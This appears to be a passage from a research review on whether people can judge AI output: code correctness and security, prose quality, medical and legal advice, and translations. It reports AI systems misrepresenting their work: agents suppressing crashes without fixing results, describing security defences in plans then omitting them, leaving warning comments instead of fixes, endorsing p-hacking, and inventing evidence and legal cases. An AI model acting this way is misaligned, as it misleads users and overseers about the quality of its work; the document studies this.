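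In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) compared three groups of 54 people who make software by vibe coding: "non-developers" with no formal programming training, "novices" who had done some coursework or small projects, and professionals. ChatGPT was the most popular tool in every group.

The three groups tended to agree that AI-generated code is sometimes clean and well structured but often flawed. They were giving opinions about AI code in general and did not judge a particular program, so their answers don't show whether they could find the flaws in one.

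The groups differed more in what they did when something went wrong. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they sometimes gave up on debugging because they could not understand the AI's code. The median answer was 4 among non-developers, 3 among novices and 2 among professionals. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of debugging the code themselves. About 45% of professionals said they always checked code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers. A professional who reports checking may mean reading the code, while a non-developer may mean clicking through the program.

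When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long and how much people had used AI for coding, and how many hours a week they coded without it, the group labels no longer predicted checking, but hours of coding without AI did. Each step up the scale for those hours went with 15% higher odds of reporting more frequent checking.

This is weak evidence that practice at coding without AI matters more than being labelled a professional. Nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI, while about half of the professionals did so for at least 11 hours a week, so the labels and the hours are correlated. A sample of 162 is too small to rule out that either matters. Careful people may also choose to keep writing code by hand. The survey relies entirely on self-reports, so it cannot show whether people who checked more often also found more faults.

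### What counts as success in real sessions

In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people in software occupations reached "verified success" in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. They reached at least partial success in 89% and 88% of those sessions, respectively. These differences are smaller than one might expect if telling good results from bad required training in software.

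But occupation is a poor guide to who can program. Many scientists write code every week, and the study counts them as working outside software. An AI model also had to infer each person's occupation from the session, which it could do in about 70% of cases.

How well people understood the task made a larger difference. Across all kinds of session, people the AI model rated as novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those it rated intermediate or higher. These figures adjust for differences in the type and value of the work, among other things. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success in 4% of cases and experts in 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

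These results fit the idea that domain knowledge helps people get what they want from AI. For two reasons, it is harder to say whether those people can tell that the AI's output is right.

Anthropic judged success from transcripts, where the evidence could be the user's approval. For example, it could have counted a booking page that exposes customers' phone numbers as a success because the salon owner wrote "Perfect, thank you."

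Hidden faults could make the gap between occupations much wider than it looks. In 100 code-producing sessions from each group, software workers would have 34 verified successes and people in other occupations 29. If 2 of the 34 and 9 of the 29 contained a serious hidden fault, the software workers would have 32 sound results and the others 20, but the published percentages would be the same. These fault counts are invented, and Anthropic's data cannot show whether the real ones differ between the groups. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, but Anthropic suggests they may simply be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

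A different problem is that the expertise rating overlaps with the measure of success. The AI model rated expertise by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Asking for a test therefore makes a user look more expert, and it also makes the transcript more likely to contain a passing test, which counts towards verified success. Some of the link between expertise and success may come from this overlap. Asking for the right test is a real part of verification, but the ratings do not show whether experts would notice a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

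Users made most of the planning decisions but left most of the execution to Claude, and this affects which faults they are likely to notice. The salon owner can decide that customers may cancel up to a day in advance and then test that rule. But the AI usually decides where the page stores telephone numbers and who can read them.

More expert users also had Claude do more between instructions. One prompt from an expert typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts, who got the most out of Claude, therefore had the most to check after each request.

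### Why a working program is weak evidence

People who cannot program usually judge software by whether it runs, which is some evidence that it is correct. Suppose an AI writes 100 programs, of which 80 are correct and run, and 20 are wrong. If 5 of the wrong ones crash, 80 of the 95 that run are correct. Seeing a program run should therefore raise a person's confidence in it slightly, from 80% to about 84%.

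Now suppose the AI runs each program itself and revises it until it stops crashing, as Llama did in Virk and Liu's study. If the revisions stop the crashes without correcting the results, all 100 programs run but only 80 are correct, and the user can't tell which 80 by checking whether a program runs. The revisions may also correct some results. But an AI that removes the obvious signs of failure before a person sees the work leaves that person with less evidence for judging it.

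A polished appearance may have a similar effect. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. In these conversations users gave more direction, and were, for instance, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

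One explanation is that finished-looking work discourages questions. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, and that people may test a program or show a draft to a colleague outside the conversation, where the researchers could not see it. The differences are small, and the study did not measure whether users accepted more mistakes.

One biologist in Hugie and colleagues' study realised afterwards that they had trusted a plot without checking the code behind it. According to the biologist, the plot was correct and "matched expectations". People learn from experiences like this to rely on charts that look right. This usually does no harm, but they will miss an AI mistake that produces the chart they expected.

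Feeling sure of an answer is not a much better guide. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave maths problems to small groups of students and academic staff, who could use ChatGPT. On the hardest problem, which asked for the best solution within a set of constraints, 47.8% of the answers were correct, but the share of people who believed their answer was correct was about 35 percentage points higher. Only those who had used ChatGPT were counted in the second figure, so the two figures may not describe the same people. The gap is a reason to test properly how well confidence matches accuracy, but it is not a good measure of that match.

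People may also accept a result because it is the one they hoped for. Companies often run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes experimenters who asked an AI agent whether their new version did significantly better in any seven-day period. In some sessions the agent went along with such requests and suggested, for example, removing the days with unfavourable results.

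P-hacking means searching through ways of analysing the data until one gives a statistically significant result. With the usual 5% threshold, a change that has no effect will appear to have one in about 1 test out of 20. If an experimenter tries 20 unrelated measures on such a change, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. The experimenter then has a positive result, a correct calculation and a chart. A manager who sees only the chart cannot tell how many other analyses the experimenter tried first.

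## Can people without security training tell whether AI-written code is secure?

Security faults are rarely as easy to see as a discount code that fails to change a shopper's total. A program with a security fault usually does everything its owner asked for, and the fault shows only when someone exploits it. For example, the program might send a customer's telephone number to a stranger who tries to get it, when the owner is not there to see.

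### A booking page with a missing rule

The salon's booking page keeps its records on a server, a computer that answers requests over the internet. When a customer logs in and opens "My bookings", the page requests that customer's records from the server and displays them. A secure server checks who made the request and does not send one customer's records to another. If the AI never wrote that check, the server will send any record to anyone who requests it. Nothing looks wrong on the screen, because the page requests only the logged-in customer's records.

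| What happens | Server with the rule | Server without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The owner books a haircut | The booking appears in the calendar | The booking appears in the calendar |
| A customer logs in and opens "My bookings" | The customer sees only their own bookings | The customer sees only their own bookings |
| A second customer does the same | The second customer sees only their own bookings | The second customer sees only their own bookings |
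| A stranger requests a customer's record from the server | The server refuses | The server sends the name and telephone number |

The owner can carry out the first three tests, but the page passes them whether or not the rule exists. No button on the page sends the fourth request, so customers won't find the gap by accident and complain. More testing of the same kind would not help. If the salon has 500 customers and each may read only their own record, 500 combinations of reader and record are permitted and 249,500 (500 × 499) are forbidden. An owner who logs in under two names checks two permitted combinations and no forbidden ones.

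The harm from most faults depends on how often people run into them, but attackers go looking for security faults. A security fault that no customer would run into in ten years could expose every customer's details in a page's first week online.

Real websites have had this fault. A 2025 entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known security faults, concerns sites generated by Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions in ordinary language. According to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), the entry (CVE-2025-48757) documents databases with inadequate rules about who could read which rows, so attackers could access users' data without logging in. The fault has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. A CVE entry records that a fault exists, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

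A programmer who reads the server's code can discover that the rule is missing. But nothing in the code marks where the rule should be, so even a programmer has to think to look for it.

### What programmers let through

Researchers usually study this by asking people to write a program with an AI's help and then searching the finished program for faults. If the researchers find a fault, the person either missed it or decided to leave it.

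Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), describe a 2023 experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues in which 47 students and professionals did security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 wrote less secure code than those who could not, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues cite the experiment in their 2026 briefing paper, *Insecure by design?*, when they warn that developers often assume the AI "knows better". In the experiment, participants with security experience were less inclined to trust the assistant's suggestions and copy them.

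Another experiment from 2023 was more reassuring. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 student programmers to write a shopping list program in C, half of them with an assistant based on OpenAI's code-cushman-001. The students with the assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the other students did. Earlier research had found security faults in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote for risky tasks. But Sandoval (2026) points out in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that people edit and reject suggestions, so the finished code might be more secure than the AI's raw output.

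The tasks may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. C makes programmers manage memory by hand, and students make many mistakes at this with or without help. If nine out of ten unaided programs contain a serious fault, an assistant can't make the results much worse. Perry's participants worked on tasks where choosing the wrong method could make a working program insecure, so a plausible suggestion from the AI could do more damage. Sandoval accepts that the results could differ for a web application, which tends to have different faults.

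The results also conflict less than they seem to. Both groups in Sandoval's experiment wrote plenty of bugs, so "no worse than control" does not mean that the code was safe. The result suggests that the assistant did little extra harm, but not that the students were good at noticing faults.

Both assistants are long out of date. Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with Google's Gemini, published in March 2026. They hired 159 developers, with an average of six and a half years' experience, through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Each built a small website where users could register, log in and save links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Gemini, and a third the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security.

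Two researchers then checked each program for five common faults and gave a point for each one it avoided. Among the 138 programs that worked, the average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The table shows the percentage of working programs that had each fault.

| Fault | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
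|---|---|---|---|
| Stores passwords unsafely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Lets text that a user types act as a database command (SQL injection) | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Lets text that a user types run as code in a web page (cross-site scripting) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Accepts data without properly checking it | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cannot tell whether a user meant to send a request (cross-site request forgery) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

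Developers were best at avoiding the vulnerabilities they had thought about. Nineteen said they had guarded against SQL injection, and that vulnerability was rare in all three groups. Only four said they had guarded against request forgery, and nearly every program was open to it. Gemini seems to have helped most with password storage and hardly at all with request forgery.

The developers did not seem to know how much they had missed. They rated the security of their own programs between 5.2 and 5.5 on average on a seven-point scale, although the programs typically had three of the five faults. The ratings were about the same with and without AI, unlike in Perry's experiment.

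Programming experience helped modestly. According to the paper's results table, about five more years of experience (one standard deviation) raised the odds of avoiding a fault by 23%, an odds ratio of 1.23. The paper's text also gives a ratio of 1.43. With those extra years, a developer who would otherwise score 2 out of 5 would score about 2.25 under the first ratio or 2.44 under the second.

Security experience did not measurably help. The 82 developers who had some averaged 1.95 and the 56 who had none averaged 2.20, a difference that could be due to chance. However, Jost and colleagues counted a single course or a spare-time project as security experience. Only three of the 159 developers had a degree in IT security, and ten had worked for a company in that field, so the result is weak evidence about specialists.

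Developers without security experience scored higher with paid Gemini (2.68) than developers with security experience (2.00), while the two groups scored almost the same without AI. Perhaps the first group followed Gemini's advice more readily. One developer reported trusting the code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to tell whether it was insecure. Another reasoned that "it is their paid version, so it must generate good code, right?" The groups were small, but following an AI may sometimes work better than overruling it based on a little training, though the people who followed it still could not tell when it was wrong.

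### Distrust without detection

When a person and an AI write a program together, either may have introduced a fault. *Supporting Students in Navigating LLM-Generated Insecure Code* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people reject weak code. Its participants were 61 undergraduates in a security class, 60 of whom had taken or were taking a university course in the subject. About half said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, and 18% said they trusted it.

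The students then did two Python tasks with an assistant based on CodeGen, a small language model. The researchers had set up the assistant to suggest insecure code. In one task, it suggested an encryption method well known to be insecure, which turns identical blocks of text into identical scrambled blocks, so patterns in the original remain in the encrypted text. The code ran without errors. More than 95% of the students accepted weak code before they received any feedback on it.

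The students were suspicious of AI code in general, but they still had to recognise the flaws in the code they were given. The experiment doesn't show how often students would accept weak code from an ordinary assistant, which would suggest it less often. The instructor had also provided the assistant, which may have made it seem safer than it was.

Professionals may also have difficulty telling whether AI-written code is secure. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which 30 professional developers were more likely to write insecure code when their AI tool had been tampered with to suggest it.

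Reviewing a repair is a different task because the reviewer already knows that there is a fault. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (November 2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to compare repairs to four real faults in Java programs. For each fault, participants read a description and chose between a patch by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both patches had passed the relevant tests and the researchers had checked them by hand, so the experiment shows which patches reviewers prefer, but not whether they would catch a bad one.

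The researchers analysed answers from 93 people, after excluding those who withheld consent or failed attention checks. Participants mentioned security in 45% of the reasons they gave for their choices, and ease of understanding in 36%. Some preferred the patch with more or better comments, but comments are only an indirect sign of quality, and an AI can write them just as easily for a patch that doesn't work.

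In 79 of the 372 explanations, participants said or implied that their chosen patch fixed the fault better, though both patches fixed it. Some may have noticed real differences in thoroughness, while others may have judged by how convincing the patch looked. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two patches. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human patch.

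### How much there is to find

Missing security faults matters more if AI-written code has many of them. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable. They randomly picked 200 live web applications from this collection and searched them for security faults. AI systems proposed faults, and two researchers with security expertise confirmed or rejected them.

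They confirmed 1,186 faults and rated about two-thirds of them high or critical. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one fault, and 64% had faults in access control, the category that includes the salon's missing rule. The most common cause, behind 55% of the faults, was the AI breaking a security rule that the user's request did not mention. Deng and colleagues note that such omissions often have no effect on what users see.

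One application's login code looked up the account for an email address and let the person in without checking the password. A comment in the code said to add the check later, but nobody did. An owner who typed the right password would have seen the login work. Anyone could have found the fault by typing a wrong password, if they had thought to try it.

The audit shows that someone who has made a web application with these tools should expect it to have security faults, even if it seems to work well. It does not show that AI writes less secure applications than people do, because Deng and colleagues did not audit human-written ones in the same way. It also does not establish how many of the makers could program.

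Benchmarks measure the gap between working and secure code more precisely. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SusVibes, a benchmark first released in December 2025. Its current version has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that human programmers wrote with a security fault and later fixed. An AI agent has to write the feature again from a description of what it should do. One set of tests then checks whether the code works, and another checks whether it is secure.

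SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 57% of tasks, the most of any agent in the study, but its code was both working and secure in only 11.8% of tasks. Across all the agents and models, more than 70% of the working code was insecure. In one task, an agent rewrote a password check for Django, a widely used web framework. The new check worked, but differences in its response time, too small to notice when logging in, could reveal which usernames existed.

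Newer models do better. The security company Endor Labs runs its own version of SusVibes and publishes the results in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The September figures below come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

| Agent and model | Date in 2026 | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that was secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
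| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Endor Labs does not count solutions in which the agent recalled or looked up the original fix, and it leaves out tasks whose security tests are unreasonably strict. The agents were told to follow security best practices, but not that the task involved a known fault.

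Two of the agents in the table produced working code equally often, but one produced secure code more than twice as often as the other. A user who judged them by whether their programs ran would have seen no difference. Even a full set of functional tests, which is much more thorough than the salon owner's afternoon of clicking, reveals little about security. Of all the code that Fable 5.1 wrote, 37% was working and secure, and of the code that passed every functional test, 43% was secure.

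Haynes gives an example from a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The secure version copies some data and then records its length. If a programmer swaps those two steps, every functional test still passes, but the program can write data where it should not. A practitioner who read both versions could easily miss the difference.

Other tests have found that much working code is insecure. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports on a study funded by the security company Checkmarx. The four models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 83–95% of the tasks, but only 24–36% of their answers both worked and avoided the fault the task was designed to test. In several cases, a model described the right defence in its planning notes and then left it out of the code, so a person who read only the plan would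 have been falsely reassured.

Veracode, another security company, tracked more than 100 models for a year. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that their pass rate on Veracode's security tests stayed at 56%. Veracode used different tests and many more models than Endor Labs, so this result does not contradict the improvement among the newest models. All three companies profit from concern about insecure code, but Zhao and colleagues, most of them at universities, found a similar gap.

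SusVibes probably overstates how often AI gets an ordinary piece of code wrong, because its tasks are ones where human programmers had already made mistakes. But an application has many places where a fault can occur. If an AI writes each of 20 sensitive features securely 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only about 12% of such applications will have all 20 written securely.

### Programmers, specialists and everyone else

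Perry, Sandoval, Jost, Park, Iannone and their colleagues all tested people who could program or were studying computing. The salon owner cannot read code, so would probably do no better than these participants at finding faults in it. But the participants did badly enough to show that being able to program is not enough to judge whether code is secure.

To catch a security fault, people seem to need to know that particular kind of fault and look for it. Jost's developers usually avoided SQL injection but almost never avoided request forgery in the same programs. A general security course did not reliably protect Park's students from a standard example of bad encryption. Glas and colleagues cite interviews in which developers were confident that they could catch security faults in AI code, though they were worse at identifying the risks than they believed.

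Technical skill can even make the AI's work less secure. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the faults from their audit, restored each project to its state before the fault appeared, and asked an AI agent to do the same job again. An agent using GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the fault in 26% of runs when given a short, non-expert request, and in 46% when given detailed technical instructions. The researchers think the agent followed the detailed instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. A programmer who can specify a feature but overlooks a security requirement might therefore get less secure code than a beginner who leaves the details to the AI.

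On this evidence, the larger gap is between security specialists and everyone else, including most programmers. The evidence about specialists is thinner. In Deng's audit, the two researchers agreed closely on which of the proposed faults were real, but the AI systems had already shown them where to look. Two other security researchers, who reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the audit's results, found only faults already on its list. Specialists can therefore find some faults unaided, but what share they find is unknown, because Deng and colleagues do not report how many of the listed faults these two reviewers missed.

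Programmers who are not security specialists have an advantage over people who cannot program, because they can understand a fault once something draws their attention to it. In about a fifth of the runs in which Deng's agents reintroduced a fault, the agent had identified the risk, and it often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. A programmer who opened the file and read "add password verification here" would know that the login was unfinished, but the salon owner would have no reason to open the file.

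## Can ordinary readers judge AI writing?

The salon owner cannot read the booking page's code, but can read anything an AI writes in plain English. A reader can tell whether a medicine leaflet is clear, but a clear leaflet can still give the wrong dose. Judging whether a text is good is different from judging whether it is true, and most experiments have tested only one of the two.

### Which passage is better written?

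*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared AI systems with 28 trained writers, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Annie Ernaux and David Foster Wallace. Both got the same instructions: 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of what the passage should contain. The writers chose which authors to imitate and took as long as they liked.

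In one version of the contest, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro only these instructions. In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Judges saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content and chose the better-written one, without knowing which was which. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 131 lay people with college degrees.

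Three trained judges and five lay judges voted on each pair of passages, one by a human and one by an AI. When the AI had only the instructions, the trained judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the 150 pairs. The lay judges preferred the AI passage in 56%, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in six. After the AI was fine-tuned, the trained judges preferred its passage in 62.2% of 90 pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%.

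*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) leaves less doubt about the lay preference because it had more general readers, 516 in all, also college-educated. The two papers share the same 28 trained readers, authors, AI models and numbers of pairs, so they amount to one experiment on trained readers. The 131 lay judges may also be among the 516.

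The larger study reports odds ratios, with values above 1 favouring the AI. For writing quality, when the AI had only the instructions, the ratio was 1.82 among general readers and 0.13 among trained readers. Each ratio is the odds that an AI passage wins divided by the odds that a human passage wins. General readers chose the AI about 57% of the time, which is about 1.35 times as often as they chose the human passage, not 1.82 times. The odds were therefore about 1.35 to 1 for an AI passage and 1 to 1.35 for a human one, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.35 squared, or about 1.82. The same calculation gives the other percentages in this table.

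| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| As better written (AI with instructions only) | 27% | 57% |
| As closer to the author's style (AI with instructions only) | 29% | 51% |
| As better written (fine-tuned AI) | 58% | 70% |
| As closer to the author's style (fine-tuned AI) | 74% | 80% |

Individual trained readers chose the human passage about 73% of the time. The majority-vote figure is higher, at 82.7%, because it leaves out dissenting votes. General readers also favored AI prose in a blind *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite. Of more than 86,000 participants, 54% preferred the AI's text.

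### The reasons readers gave

Judges also had to explain their choices. Lay judges often wrote that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. They called passages "moving" or "beautiful" but seldom said why. Trained judges wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, compared with 79 for lay judges) and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm, and marked passages down for explaining too much.

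Sometimes the two groups noticed the same thing and disagreed about its value. One pair of passages described a man sending a defensive email to his family, friends and coworkers. A trained judge liked the "idiosyncratic narrative voice" of the second passage. A lay judge found that passage too conversational, had to reread it, and preferred the plainer one.

Trained judges could explain their preferences in detail and still choose the AI's writing. In a pair of passages imitating Marilynne Robinson, one trained judge admired the rhythm of a sentence by the fine-tuned AI that begins "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking". A lay judge preferred the same passage and called it "very poetic".

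### Mistakes, tastes or a nose for AI?

General readers seem to share a mild preference for the AI's writing, though they differ a great deal as individuals. When the AI had only the instructions, their agreement about quality was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Trained readers scored 0.41. General readers' low agreement might mean that they are bad judges, but if they had been guessing, they would have chosen the AI only half the time. The students who rated short poems for Kaufman and colleagues also agreed only loosely.

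As with the poems, no independent fact settles which passage is better written, so it is hard to call that preference a mistake. Closeness to an author's style is easier to check, since readers could compare both passages with one by the author. When judging style, general readers split almost evenly between the human writers and the AI given only instructions, while trained readers clearly favoured the humans. One lay judge of a Wallace imitation asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". That is a fair complaint about prose in general, but Wallace often wrote very long sentences, so an imitation probably should have them too.

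The trained readers are not neutral judges either. They came from the same kind of writing programme as the people whose passages they preferred, and several thought these programmes encourage a particular style. One said an MFA steers students towards a "very specific and sort of odd" way of writing. Some of their preference for human prose may have been a preference for prose like their own.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that lay and expert readers have different tastes. They collected five earlier studies in which 101 readers rated 1,471 stories by people and AI systems. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, and worked out which features best predicted each reader's ratings. They then sorted readers by these patterns, without using any information about expertise, and found two groups. The mostly lay group gave more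 weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while the group made up mainly of critics and writers cared more about the range of themes, rhythm and changes in emotion.

However, lay readers and critics had rated different stories. In one of the five studies, business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small AI model, and favoured the AI's about 58% of the time. In another, critics and writers compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, and favoured the AI's about 2% of the time. The gap could be due to a difference in taste or to the better human stories in the second study. The experiment with the 28 writers is stronger evidence here, because both groups judged the same pairs.

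A third possibility is that trained readers were partly reacting to signs of AI. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages the AI wrote from instructions alone but 3% of those it wrote after fine-tuning. Among the passages written from instructions alone, trained readers were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more AI-like. General readers showed no such tendency. In interviews afterwards, several writers said they had expected to recognise AI prose. One who often edits school essays found the passages from the fine-tuned AI "surprising and frightening".

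Some signs of AI, such as clichés, are faults in anyone's writing, so readers who react to them are not necessarily prejudiced. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices, and all three features the researchers measured accounted for about 25% combined. The rest could come from unmeasured faults or from a dislike of prose that seems machine-made. Fine-tuning cannot separate these explanations because it removed the mannerisms while also teaching the AI each author's style.

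Most people without much experience of AI text are poor at spotting it. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported an experiment in which readers tried to tell AI poems from human ones, including some by Shakespeare. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and that they rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. It also describes research in which people who use AI for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Recognising AI text may therefore depend more on having read a lot of it than on knowing how to write.

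On balance, a difference in taste explains lay readers' preference better than a mistake does. Some of the trained readers' harshness was probably a reaction to AI mannerisms. The models tested are now old, so trained readers may not prefer human passages to those written by newer models.

### Can readers tell whether it is true?

Good prose can make false claims harder to notice. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), readers compared an AI-written piece with a human one. About 54% preferred the human piece and about 25% preferred the AI's. The AI's piece contained made-up evidence, but the readers who thought it at least as good as the human one praised its clear structure and took the evidence for real research data. A reader cannot tell whether a study exists from a sentence about it. Those who preferred the human piece also made mistakes, describing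 off-topic passages as smooth and coherent. The experiment used only two texts, so its percentages may not apply to others.

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) describes three experiments that tested how willing 288 people were to act on legal advice from ChatGPT-4o or from lawyers in the UK. The advice covered traffic, planning and property law. People who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice, while those who knew it were about equally willing to act on either. In the third experiment, people told the two apart better than chance, so the preference for ChatGPT's advice probably did not depend on mistaking it for a lawyer's.

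In an article republished by Stuff, a South African technology site, the researchers suggest that one reason is that ChatGPT used more complex language, while the lawyers used simpler words but more of them. In the fiction experiments, however, lay readers tended to favor writing that was easy to follow. Perhaps people expect stories to be easy and legal advice to be difficult, and take difficulty in legal advice as a sign of expertise. The legal experiments measured whether people were willing to act on the advice, but not whether they could tell good advice from bad, and if ChatGPT's advice was sound, they had no reason to avoid it.

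Lawyers do not always check AI writing either. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that judges around the United States have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that an AI made up. One lawyer had cited numerous nonexistent cases in briefs filed in the Alabama Supreme Court. Any lawyer knows how to look up a case, so these lawyers could have found the mistakes themselves.

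In an early study of medical advice, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated even the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

People did considerably better in Denecke and Gabarron's *But it sounded confident* (2026). The 115 participants, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, judged 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and children's fevers. Ten answers were accurate and five were not. Participants disagreed that the advice was accurate in 58% of judgements of inaccurate answers and 14% of judgements of accurate ones. Treating these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.3, far above the 0.3 of the invented untrained judge at the start of this report.

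The survey task may have been easier because it used common problems that many people know something about, and because the researchers had asked an AI service, Genspark, to write inaccurate answers on purpose. Accidental mistakes may be subtler. The researchers decided which answers were accurate without a clinician's help. Performance varied with the problem, with 11% of participants accepting inaccurate advice about heartburn and 36% accepting it about headaches with disturbed vision. The chatbot's tone made little difference to the results.

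People who use a chatbot for a medical problem have to describe the problem well, as well as judge the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in February 2026, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Working alone, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever source they liked. They may have left out important symptoms, or failed to pick the right suggestion from several, so the trial does not separately measure how well they judged the AI's answers. But it does show that people may fail to identify a relevant condition even with the help of a model that can usually do so alone.

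### Translations from an unknown language

Someone who reads a translation from a language they don't know can judge the writing, but not whether it matches the original. Clumsy wording used to give them some warning that the translation might be wrong. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) points out that early machine translation was often awkward, but current AI systems often write very fluently.

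Specialist texts are even harder for ordinary readers to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts assessed how three commercial AI systems translated Galen, an ancient physician who wrote in Greek. The researchers warn that fluent English can hide serious errors from readers without Greek, and advise them to check the names of substances, body parts and diseases against other scholarship. Such checks draw on domain knowledge, so a historian of medicine who knows no Greek might still notice a drug that Galen could not have prescribed.

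In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped an imaginary Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish and English, rated each translation, and chose which of two pictures showed where she had been. Two translations were correct and two contained errors. The researchers had selected these errors from the output of AI models or caused them by altering the Spanish.

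In one message the woman wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The English version was "Write letters and signs of many languages." One picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the other showed sticky notes on a wall. A visitor who relied on the English would probably have chosen the sticky notes.

The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed errors of every kind. The 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes in meaning. The 63 with no Spanish did not rate any kind of faulty translation detectably lower than a correct one. They even accepted "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", although earlier tests had shown that English speakers could spot such errors without knowing Spanish. Perhaps they thought the original was odd. The group was small and each person saw only two faulty translations, so the experiment could have missed a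 slight ability to spot errors.

Visitors who knew less Spanish were also less confident in their choice of picture, so they seem to have had some idea of their limits. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who knew no Spanish relied on the translations because they could not evaluate them and did not know what else to do.

Readers have even less to judge by when a text is translated into a language they don't know, because they cannot read the result. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish to judge Spanish translations of 20 sentences about COVID-19. Participants decided whether each was safe to send to a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed checking by someone who knew both languages. Half of the translations were good enough to send. Most of the others contained serious errors that researchers had introduced,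 such as a changed or missing detail.

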